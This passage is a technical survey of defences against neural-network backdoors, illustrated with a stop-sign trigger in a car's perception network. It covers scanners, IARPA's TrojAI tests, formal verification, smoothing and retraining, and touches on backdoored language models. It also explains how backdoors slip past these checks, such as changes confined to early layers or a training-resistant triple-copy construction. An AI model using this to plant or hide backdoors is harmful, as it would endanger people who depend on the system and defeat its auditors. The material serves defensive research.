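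Object detectors are harder to search than classifiers because they propose many boxes in each picture, and a trigger could affect any of them. In one of IARPA's rounds, the time limit was ten minutes per network, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, built by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, needs a few hundred seconds. It picks the most promising pairs of labels, tries for a few steps to shift every box towards the target label, then continues with only the boxes that respond most. On 594 networks from two rounds, 290 of which had been tampered with, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

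ODSCAN also searches only for polygons, a common trigger shape in IARPA's image rounds. That restriction suited the test, but an attacker can choose any shape.

Backdoors with a low success rate are especially hard to confirm. The patterns that ODSCAN recovers from tampered networks often work only 50–70% of the time, while adversarial patches can work more than 50% of the time on untampered ones. Because these ranges overlap, ODSCAN also checks the network's confidence in each changed box. A planted trigger that works 60% of the time would fall within the overlap and still be dangerous in traffic. If the tracker takes a majority vote over nine frames, as in the earlier example, a 60% error rate in each frame gives the wrong label 73% of the time.

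### Learning from networks with known backdoors

Weight analysis compares the suspect network with reference networks instead of running the search. The auditor collects reference networks similar to the suspect one, some clean and some with backdoors planted for the purpose. For each layer of each network, software calculates features such as the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights vary, and the *singular values*, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The software then trains a small classifier to use these features to distinguish clean reference networks from tampered ones, and applies it to the suspect network.

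Most of these features don't depend on the order of the units. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, moves many weights to new positions without changing what the network computes. The layer's largest weight keeps the same value, so an attacker can't hide a change to it by shuffling the units.

One of the simplest classifiers is a weighted sum of the features $z_1,\dots,z_k$, converted into a probability:

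$$P(\text{tampered}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1z_1+\dots+a_kz_k+c)}}$$

Training on the reference networks sets the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and $c$. One TrojAI method used a network's individual weights as features. It tested how well each weight on its own separated clean from tampered reference networks, and kept the best 1,000.

The usual measure for comparing such detectors is *ROC-AUC*, the probability that the detector gives a random tampered network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0. On networks trained from random starting weights to read German traffic signs, the method with individual weights scored 0.44. Sorting the weights within each layer by size before comparing them raised this to 0.90. For one design in an IARPA round, however, sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80. The networks in that round probably started from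 the same public network, so a weight in a given position had a similar role in each of them, and sorting removed that information.

Weight analysis is harder on large networks, because a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues kept the data and trigger type constant and found that detection got worse as the networks grew. They advise caution about this result because a larger network also yields more features, so the classifier needs more reference networks to learn from. They also expect a demanding task to make detection easier, because it leaves the network less spare capacity to hide a backdoor. Driving networks are large and have a demanding task, so it isn't obvious which effect would dominate.

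Obtaining reference networks is a bigger practical obstacle. A manufacturer could train dozens of copies of its own vision network and plant backdoors in half of them, at considerable expense. A regulator or accident investigator with a single car has no such set of networks.

### IARPA's sealed tests

Over the whole programme, IARPA's evaluation team trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, the competing teams received a training set of networks and were told which ones had backdoors. They then submitted detectors as software packages, and the organisers ran these on machines isolated from the internet, using test networks that the teams never saw. This prevented anyone from inspecting a network by hand and entering the answer. The organisers held back another set of networks to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated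 submissions.

The early rounds used images of artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, the same images in which Liu and colleagues found many natural backdoors. A network could have up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only in a particular colour or on a particular part of the sign. The later object-detection rounds introduced triggers that made a network miss an object, detect one that wasn't there, or give one the wrong location or label.

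| Round | Sealed test networks | Trigger inversion, best ROC-AUC | Weight analysis, ROC-AUC of two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | not given |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | not given |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | not given |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | not given |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.68 and 0.99 |
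| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.88 and 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.52 and 0.75 |

Differences of two or three hundredths mean little here. With 100 networks, half of them tampered, a measured score of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The drop for weight analysis in the last row is much larger. The method using individual weights scored 0.99 and 0.96 in the two 2022 rounds but 0.52 in 2023, about the same as guessing. The 2022 object-detection round used one data set and two network designs, while the 2023 round used several data sets and three designs, with only 121 training networks to cover them all. ODSCAN, which doesn't need to be trained on similar networks, scored 0.93 in the same round.

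Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small networks with good reference sets.

A detector's output may not be a reliable probability. The organisers at first used a score that heavily penalised confident wrong answers, and some detectors that ranked the networks fairly well did very badly on it. One detector in August 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but received nine times the penalty it would have received for answering "50%" for every network. If such a detector gives a car's network a 97% probability of tampering, that figure is not a reliable estimate of the actual probability.

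Detectors can also score well because the triggers are easy to find. Two teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in a round with language models, but the round had only 12 test networks. The models had also memorised their trigger phrases so thoroughly that they completed them from the first word. Reese and colleagues still describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

### Detectors that learned the test

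A detector can do well on the networks its developers practised on and badly on others. To measure this, the organisers ran each detector submitted to the second, third and fourth image-classification rounds on the networks from all three. One team's detector did well on the third round, which its developers had built it for, but poorly on the other two. Another did well only on the fourth. A team that included researchers from Purdue and Rutgers improved over time. Its second-round detectors did poorly on the fourth round, but its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second and reasonably on the third.

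All three rounds used much the same task, with similar signs and scenes. If detectors lose accuracy between rounds this similar, an auditor can't expect a published score to hold for a car's vision network. Some detectors did transfer well. One that examined small game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one simulated world and 0.98 in a new version of it, without adjustment. But Reese and colleagues found that moving a detector from one field to another, such as from pictures to text, usually required a lot of new work.

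The organisers also compared each detector's results on the training, test and held-back networks. The Purdue and Rutgers team's early submissions to the fourth round did very well on the training networks but poorly on the other two sets. A later version did worse on the training networks but improved enough on the others to reach the round's target. In the cases they examined, the organisers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the sealed test set, because results on it were not clearly better than on the held-back networks. The scores in the table are therefore good evidence of how well the detectors worked on unseen networks of the same kind, although attackers who know how a detector works can lower its success.

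### Scanners that examine only the last layers

Some newer scanners work in milliseconds because they examine only the end of the network. In the last layer of a classifier, each label $t$ has its own list of weights $w_t$ and a constant $b_t$, and its score is

$$z_t = w_t\cdot h + b_t$$

where $h$ is the list of values that the earlier layers pass on. For a backdoor to work on almost any picture, the target label's score has to be the highest whenever the trigger is present. Training often achieves this partly by raising the target label's weights.

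A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego added up the weights for each label and tested whether one total was an outlier. For five labels with totals of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.0, the gap between the two largest totals is 83% of the range. The standard threshold for five values is 71% at 95% confidence, so the label with a total of 5.0 is suspicious.

Yu and colleagues found that backdoors do not consistently produce large weights. In one tampered ResNet-18, the target label's weights looked normal, but its constant $b_t$ was larger than any other label's. In other networks, only the shape of the weight distribution changed. Their scanner, DFBScanner, combines several such clues and compares the result with what is typical of clean networks. In tests on more than 5,000 tampered image classifiers, it caught 97.17% and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond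 per network.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related scanner, HTell. It feeds random numbers directly into a model's last layers and records which labels come out. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of internal values that lead to the attacker's target label, so random values produce that label unusually often. HTell caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 tampered classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.11% of about 700 clean ones.

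These figures are better than those from IARPA's image rounds, but they come from the developers' own collections of networks rather than a sealed test run by someone else. Both collections consist of image classifiers. An end-to-end network that outputs a steering angle has no labels, so there is none that could stand out. The scanners also examine little or nothing of the earlier layers. If someone changes only those layers, the last layer stays identical to the original, and a scanner that examines only the last layer must return the same result for both networks.

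None of these tests included a commercial driving network. The object detectors in IARPA's 2023 round were the closest. Each was about 300 megabytes, or roughly 74 million weights at 32 bits per weight. The programme's largest networks, with up to nine billion weights, were language models.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that can label language models "backdoored" or "suspicious". It labeled four of five tampered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". An auditor who acted only on the "backdoored" label would have caught four of the five tampered models with no false alarms. Acting on "suspicious" as well would have flagged every clean model. Even for the "backdoored" label, 17 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of up to about 16% would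 be consistent with this result.

### What a positive result means

A positive result from a scanner, like the discovery of a trigger-like pattern, has to be weighed against how rare tampering is. Take an illustrative scanner that detects 90% of tampered networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and assume again that one network in 1,000 is tampered. Nobody has measured that last figure for cars. Among 100,000 networks, 100 are tampered and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged network is tampered is

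$$\frac{90}{90+4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

A negative result is more reassuring, because only about one in 9,500 networks that pass has been tampered with, down from one in 1,000 before the scan.

A flag from the same scanner would be right 95% of the time in IARPA's tests, because half of the networks there had backdoors.

The illustrative scanner is also better than most scanners in the table. If the scores of clean and tampered networks follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.93 means detecting about 67% of tampered networks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.96 means detecting about 80%. Detecting 90% would require a ROC-AUC of about 0.98.

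When tampering is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than raising the detection rate. If one network in 1,000 had been tampered with, 9.3% of the networks DFBScanner flags would be tampered ones, based on the rates its developers report. HTell catches slightly more tampered networks but also raises more false alarms, so only 4.5% of the networks it flags would be tampered ones.

Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many networks quickly, then trigger inversion to examine the ones it flags. If a second scanner had the same rates as the illustrative one and made its mistakes independently, 24% of the networks that both flagged would have been tampered with. In practice, scanners' mistakes overlap. In most of IARPA's early rounds, some clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. But weight analysis produces only a score, while trigger inversion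 produces a pattern that the auditor can print, stick on a sign and show to the car.

A scan is most informative when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If evidence from a crash puts the chance of tampering at 10%, a positive result from the illustrative scanner raises it to 67%.

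## Formal verification of a perception network

A scanner may find no trigger because it searched in the wrong place. Formal verification can rule out triggers within a defined set of inputs, because it covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tried. The auditor supplies the network, the set and a property the output should have, such as "the highest score is for 'stop'". The verifier returns a proof that the property holds throughout the set, a *counterexample* (an input in the set that violates it), or no answer if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise.

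The sticker's 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, too many to test one by one. But a verifier can treat the squares as 64 unknown numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and analyze all the patterns at once.

### Interval bounds by hand

Suppose a sticker has only two squares, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the rest of the picture stays the same. Two units compute

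$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

The score for "stop" exceeds the score for "give way" by $2-h_1$ and exceeds the score for "speed limit" by $1.5-h_1-h_2$. The auditor wants to prove that both differences are always positive.

*Interval bounds* carry the smallest and largest possible values through the network step by step. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1. The lead of "stop" over "give way" is therefore between 1 and 2, which proves that no pattern on this sticker can turn "stop" into "give way".

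For "speed limit", the bounds put the lead between $1.5-1-1=-0.5$ and 1.5. Since the lower bound is negative, the property remains undecided. In fact, no sticker can bring the lead down to −0.5, because $h_1$ is 1 only when the first square is white and the second is black, and $h_2$ is then 0. The bounds are loose because the calculation handles each unit separately, even though both depend on the same two squares.

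### Splitting into cases

An exact solver can determine whether the property holds by checking the cases where a unit is on or off separately. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $h_1$ is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. If $x_2\ge x_1$, the same holds with the units swapped. The lead is positive in both cases, which proves the property. Within each case the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and standard software handles such problems well.

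The number of cases is a problem because it can reach $2^n$ for $n$ units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives up to $2\times10^{90}$ cases. Their solver delays splitting a unit into cases for as long as it can, and many units never needed splitting. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

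Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem in this class quickly, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Logic puzzles show where the difficulty comes from. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 for false and 1 for true. The expression

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

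is 1 if "$a$ or $b$" is true and 0 otherwise. For "not $a$, or $b$", the expression $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ does the same job. The two add up to 2 only if both statements are true, so a verifier that can prove the sum stays below 2 has proved that the puzzle has no solution. (Extra units can rule out fractional values of $a$ and $b$.) A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, including ones with thousands of variables.

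NP-completeness describes only the worst case, so a particular driving network might be easier to verify. If the set of inputs is small, many units stay on or stay off for every input in the set, and the verifier doesn't have to consider the two cases separately for those units.

### Branch and bound

Better bounds also reduce the number of cases. When the input $z$ of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units in the example gives

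$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

The squares' brightness cancels out, so the lead over "speed limit" is at least 0.5. This proves the property without splitting, because the lines show how each unit depends on the squares.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in recent competitions, works with linear bounds of this kind. It also needs a line below each unit's output, and it adjusts the slopes of these lines (the α in its name) to get the tightest result. If the bounds still don't decide the property, it splits a unit into an "on" branch and an "off" branch, and uses further adjustable numbers (the β) to take the new condition into account. It then recomputes the bounds, closes any branch in which they prove the property, and splits the others again. Closing a branch after ten splits in a network with 300 units disposes of up to $2^{290}$ cases at once. A graphics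 processor can work on many branches in parallel.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four groups of tasks were:

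| Task | Weights | Input numbers | Time limit per task | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small pictures, simple networks | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds on average | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes on average | 8 | 12 | 1 |

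Katz and colleagues studied the aircraft networks. Some of the verification tasks originally took days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve each one in under two minutes.

The largest network had 138 million weights and took images of 150,528 colour values as input. Its verification tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. So a verifier can at least load a network of roughly the size a car might use, but whether it can prove anything depends heavily on how many inputs may vary and by how much.

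The tasks closest to driving use much smaller pictures. One group of tasks uses networks for German traffic signs, which have up to 1.8 million weights, nearly all restricted to 1 or −1, and take pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Another uses a cut-down object detector that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. A 17-megapixel camera produces about 6,300 times as many pixels as that detector takes.

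Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the network loses accuracy. For 66% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way gave the correct label and would keep it under any change of up to two brightness levels per colour value. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84%, compared with 92% for the ResNet-18 in Wang and colleagues' backdoor tests. With changes of up to eight levels, α,β-CROWN could prove the same for 35% of the pictures on a similar network, whose accuracy on unaltered pictures was 57%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 tasks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

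Verifiers have bugs too. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the computer running the network rounds. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for the second-place tool, which its developers produced in two months, largely by having an AI coding agent write it.

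A counterexample found by a verifier is no stronger evidence of tampering than one found by any other search. Untampered networks also have counterexamples, and more than a thousand were found in those used in the competition.

### Proving that no patch is a trigger

A backdoor trigger should work on most pictures, so an auditor looking for one has to check many pictures together. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for networks that classify MNIST digits. The method lets a patch of 3 by 3 pixels take any values, keeps the rest of the picture fixed and calculates bounds on each label's score. If the upper bound for the target label is below the lower bound for another label, no patch in that position can produce the target label on that picture. The method repeats this for all 676 positions.

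Pham and Sun checked 51 untampered networks for ten target labels each, using up to 100 pictures. For 455 of the 510 pairs of network and label, they proved that no patch produces the target label on all the pictures. Checking the larger networks, including one with three layers of 1,024 units, took between six minutes and four hours.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. One resistant picture for each position is enough to complete the proof, so a patch that fools 99 pictures out of 100 could still exist. To cover such patches, Pham and Sun combined proofs with random sampling. A trigger with success rate $\theta$ works on all of $K$ randomly chosen pictures with probability $\theta^K$. For a rate of 90% and five pictures, this is

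$$0.9^5\approx0.59$$

If such a trigger existed, the verifier could clear at most 41% of random sets of five pictures. If the share it clears is clearly higher, the trigger almost certainly doesn't exist. Ruling out a trigger in one small network took 95 sets for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

With these settings, the method cleared three of six small networks for all ten labels, and a fourth for nine. Checking one label took about half an hour on average in the smallest of these networks and nearly six hours in one with five layers of 50 units. When Pham and Sun lowered the required success rate to 80%, they found working triggers for two labels in a network trained only on clean data. These triggers are natural backdoors, which a verifier should report.

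They also trained 45 networks on altered data. The backdoor took hold in 33 of them, and the method recovered the planted white square every time. However, they had selected pictures on which the square was known to work, which a real auditor couldn't do.

For the stop-sign backdoor, an auditor would use only pictures of stop signs. The 7.5-centimetre sticker from the earlier example is 5 pixels wide at 30 metres, which means 75 unknown colour values, and 15 pixels wide at 10 metres, which means 675. A proof for a large patch also covers any smaller trigger that fits inside it, whatever its shape, but larger patches give looser bounds and more undecided tasks. Pham and Sun expect the same problem with triggers that cover the whole picture.

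### Detectors with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) proves that its detector can't miss backdoors of a certain kind, but it doesn't verify the network itself. The detector takes one picture for each label, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records how often the network outputs each label. It averages each label's share over the pictures and uses the largest average as the network's score. If a trigger still works when noise is added and changes pictures only slightly, the network will give some of the noisy pictures the attacker's label, which raises the score. The auditor also trains clean networks with the same architecture on a small set of pictures, and the detector raises an alarm if the suspect network's score is higher than nearly all of theirs.

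Let $\Delta$ be the largest change the trigger makes to any of the pictures, measured as a distance, and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Let $\pi$ be the smallest share of noisy copies that still get the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and $s$ the alarm threshold. Detection is certain if

$$\Delta<\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The mathematics comes from randomised smoothing, a defence that also adds noise to pictures.

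In a made-up example with $\sigma=1$, $\pi=0.9$ and $s=0.2$, the limit is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a patch of 3 by 3 pixels from black to white changes 27 values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$, so the guarantee doesn't cover even this small patch.

In experiments with faint random triggers with a distance of at most 0.75, the detector caught all 50 tampered traffic-sign networks, and the guarantee covered 49 of them. For *BadNets*-style squares, it caught 90% of the traffic-sign networks, but the guarantee covered only 15%. The detector missed backdoors that slightly warp each picture in a different way.

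These rates come from a setting that ignores the highest 20% of the comparison scores as outliers. This setting could produce false alarms on about 24% of clean networks, according to Xiang and colleagues' bound. It produced none on the traffic-sign networks but falsely flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks. With no outliers removed, the bound is close to 5%, but the guarantee covered only 5% of the traffic-sign networks with squares.

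If a network passes, any single trigger for a single label must be either fairly large or sensitive to noise. Passing therefore does not rule out a trigger the size of a sticker on a stop sign.

### Nobody can write down "every picture with a pedestrian"

Katz and colleagues could prove properties for whole ranges of situations because their networks have five inputs with a physical meaning. For example, "the other aircraft is far away" translates directly into a range of numbers. There is no such translation for "the picture contains a pedestrian", which would require an exact rule for which of the possible sets of 51 million colour values show a pedestrian. Such a rule could itself detect pedestrians, leaving little need for a trained network.

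Auditors choose some pictures and prove that the network's label for each one stays the same under small changes, usually of up to a few levels in every colour value. A sticker that turns a red pixel white changes some of those values by far more, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The toy unit with the threshold of 6 shows how a correct proof can leave a backdoor untouched. It has 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Take an input whose weighted sum is 0 and let each number change by up to 0.05. The sum can't rise above

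$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.05=5$$

so interval bounds prove that the unit stays off. The attacker changes each number by 0.08, which brings the sum to 8 and switches it on. Widening the region to 0.08 would expose the backdoor, but in a real network a region that wide may also contain ordinary adversarial examples, or leave the verifier without an answer.

### Describing a scene with a few numbers

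A partial answer is to generate images from a few meaningful numbers and let only those numbers vary. Several tasks in the 2026 competition do this, although most date from 2023 or 2024.

In the tasks with a vehicle ahead, a generative network turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture, and a second network estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. A large error in the estimate resembles the misplaced-box error that makes a car brake too late, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 12 of the 21 tasks. But the estimating network was trained together with the generator and isn't a car's perception system. A similar task for a taxiing aircraft uses its sideways position, heading error and two numbers describing the surroundings as inputs.

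Such a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on ordinary road scenes, it will probably never produce the attacker's sticker, so the proof would miss the backdoor, as a road test would. An auditor could add the sticker's colours and position as further inputs, but would have to know what kind of trigger to include. The generated pictures must also resemble real camera pictures closely enough for the result to apply to them.

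Another group of tasks, MetaRoom, computes images from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room instead of using a learned generator. The camera's position and angle vary. The verifier receives a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and these limits also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. Each proof covers only a tiny movement, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second, so covering a whole approach to a junction would take an enormous number of proofs.

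Without a formal definition of a pedestrian, an auditor can sometimes use a trusted network as the reference instead. The competition's new format for properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to refer to more than one network. An auditor could therefore check whether the approved network and the version converted for the car give the same label throughout a region, without specifying the correct label. Comparing hashes can't establish this, because conversion changes nearly every stored number. But the auditor still has to choose the region, and if the approved network already contains the backdoor, both versions will also give the same label to inputs containing the trigger.

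## Reducing the harm of a backdoor that was not found

A network can pass every road test, scan and proof and still contain a backdoor. Manufacturers can take precautions that don't depend on finding it, although each has a drawback and fails against some type of backdoor.

### Averaging over noise

*Randomised smoothing* runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture and outputs the most common label. To make each copy, the software adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. This noise disrupts any pattern that relies on exact pixel values.

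Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far this protection extends. Suppose the network gives the most common label to at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and any other label to at most a share $p_B$. Then no change to the picture shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

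can alter the smoothed answer. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.64. The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the shares can't change much. The proof assumes nothing about the network, which can be any size and can even come from an attacker.

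On ImageNet, with colour values from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Certified radius | Correct label, certified to this radius | Correct label on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 allows someone to change 100 colour values by about 25 levels each, out of 255. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy even in the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy pictures. A network without that training would probably do worse.

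Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. A car needs only the label, which took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. A camera running at 20 frames a second captures three frames in that time. With only 100 copies, the method gave no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote among the copies was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced that to 1% but took a hundred times as much computation.

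A sticker is a much larger change than these radii allow. The 7.5-centimetre sticker from the earlier example covers 75 colour values at 30 metres, and turning them all from black to white is a change of length $\sqrt{75}\approx8.7$. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the certified radius would be only about $3.8\sigma$. A radius large enough for the sticker would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white. That much noise would hide the stop sign as well as the sticker.

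A higher-resolution camera doesn't solve this. Cohen and colleagues point out that pictures with more pixels tolerate more noise, but the sticker also covers more pixels. Doubling the resolution in both directions roughly doubles the tolerable noise, but it also doubles the length of the change the sticker makes to the picture.

The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attacker can make the network wrong on a chosen picture and on everything near it, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. The toy unit with the threshold of 6 behaves this way. Noise with $\sigma=1$ changes its weighted sum by a random amount of about 1. If the attacker shifts a typical input by 8, the sum still exceeds 6 in about 98% of the noisy copies, so smoothing confirms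 the attacker's label.

Smoothing works better on backdoors whose triggers are easily disrupted. For example, noise of a few brightness levels scrambles a digital signature hidden in the lowest bits of a picture, unless the attacker protects the signature with error-correcting codes.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues adapts smoothing to networks whose output is a number between −1 and 1, such as a steering command. The smoothed network $\tilde h$ outputs the average over noisy copies instead of the most common label. For any two pictures $x$ and $y$,

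$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|$$

whatever the attacker did to the weights. To keep a change of length 1 from moving the steering by more than 0.2, this bound requires $\sigma$ to be about 19. A tighter calculation brings that down to about 4, which is still four times the range from black to white.

The paper also bounds the loss of accuracy if the correct output changes slowly from picture to picture and the pictures are evenly spread over some region. The average error then grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of colour values and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the correct output changes. For a 17-megapixel camera and $\sigma=0.5$, this is about $7{,}141L$. No two pictures are further apart than 7,141, so if any two require opposite outputs, −1 and 1, $L$ is at least 2/7,141. The bound is then at least 2, the whole range of the output,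 so it guarantees nothing. A developer can still smooth the network and measure its accuracy on real pictures, as the paper suggests.

### Retraining and pruning

Retraining a network on clean pictures often weakens a backdoor. When a backdoor comes from altered training data, many of the weights that carry it are also used for the ordinary task. Retraining adjusts those weights to fit the clean pictures, which do not reinforce the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

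Retraining on clean pictures can fail to remove a backdoor in a silent unit. Training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the error. When the toy unit is off, a small change to an incoming weight leaves it off, and a change to its outgoing weight has no effect because that weight multiplies zero. Retraining therefore leaves these weights unchanged, apart from any general shrinking of weights that the training software applies.

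*Pruning* removes units that contribute little on clean pictures, because a backdoor may depend on them. *Fine-pruning* also retrains the network to recover lost accuracy. Pruning may remove units that matter in rare but real situations, and it can miss a backdoor that an attacker has built from units that are active on clean pictures.

Reese and colleagues describe a measure, *fidelity*, that counts both the benefit and the damage of such a repair:

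$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is clean accuracy. For untampered networks, only the second fraction counts. Doing nothing scores 0 on a tampered network and 1 on an untampered one, which averages 0.5 over an even mix. In IARPA's test on traffic-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. It cut attack success to 24%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 71% in the tampered networks and 51% in the untampered ones. Pruning networks this way as a precaution would therefore do the most damage to untampered ones.

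Some methods disturb the network more drastically before repairing it. SEAM, from IARPA's programme, retrains the network on clean pictures with random labels, which removes both its normal ability and the backdoor. Retraining on a small set of correctly labelled pictures then restores the ability. Another method, ETF-FT, replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and retrains the rest. Neither method requires knowledge of the trigger.

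No amount of ordinary retraining is guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any classifier with a yes-or-no output so that *gradient descent*, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The attacker puts three identical copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the final unit don't alter the output either. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Here the error would not change, so every weight stays where it is, for any training data and any measure of error.

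An auditor who can read the weights would easily notice three identical copies, and the developer could delete two of them and retrain the third. Changing many weights at once, as pruning does, could also break the construction. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a developer who finds that retraining changes nothing has good reason to be suspicious.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired network had no backdoor left.

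### Removal without detection

For some tasks, a defender can provably remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method replaces one question with several random ones. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers on a clock with $n$ hours, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the defender picks a random number $u$ and computes

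$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The two inner results are $x+u$ and $y-u$, so $u$ cancels out. The probability that all three calls are correct is about $0.85^3$, or 61%. Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum at least 99% of the time, even if $P$ always gets the original question wrong.

Randomised smoothing also runs the network on several inputs, but all of them are close to the original picture, and the attacker may have corrupted the output for every one. In this method, each input looks like a random ordinary one, and the network must give correct outputs for most of those or it would have failed its accuracy test.

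The paper proves results of this kind for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no tasks, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve. The proofs rely on assumptions about the task, but they assume nothing about the network and need no access to its weights. The paper also shows that no secure method can work for every distribution of data.

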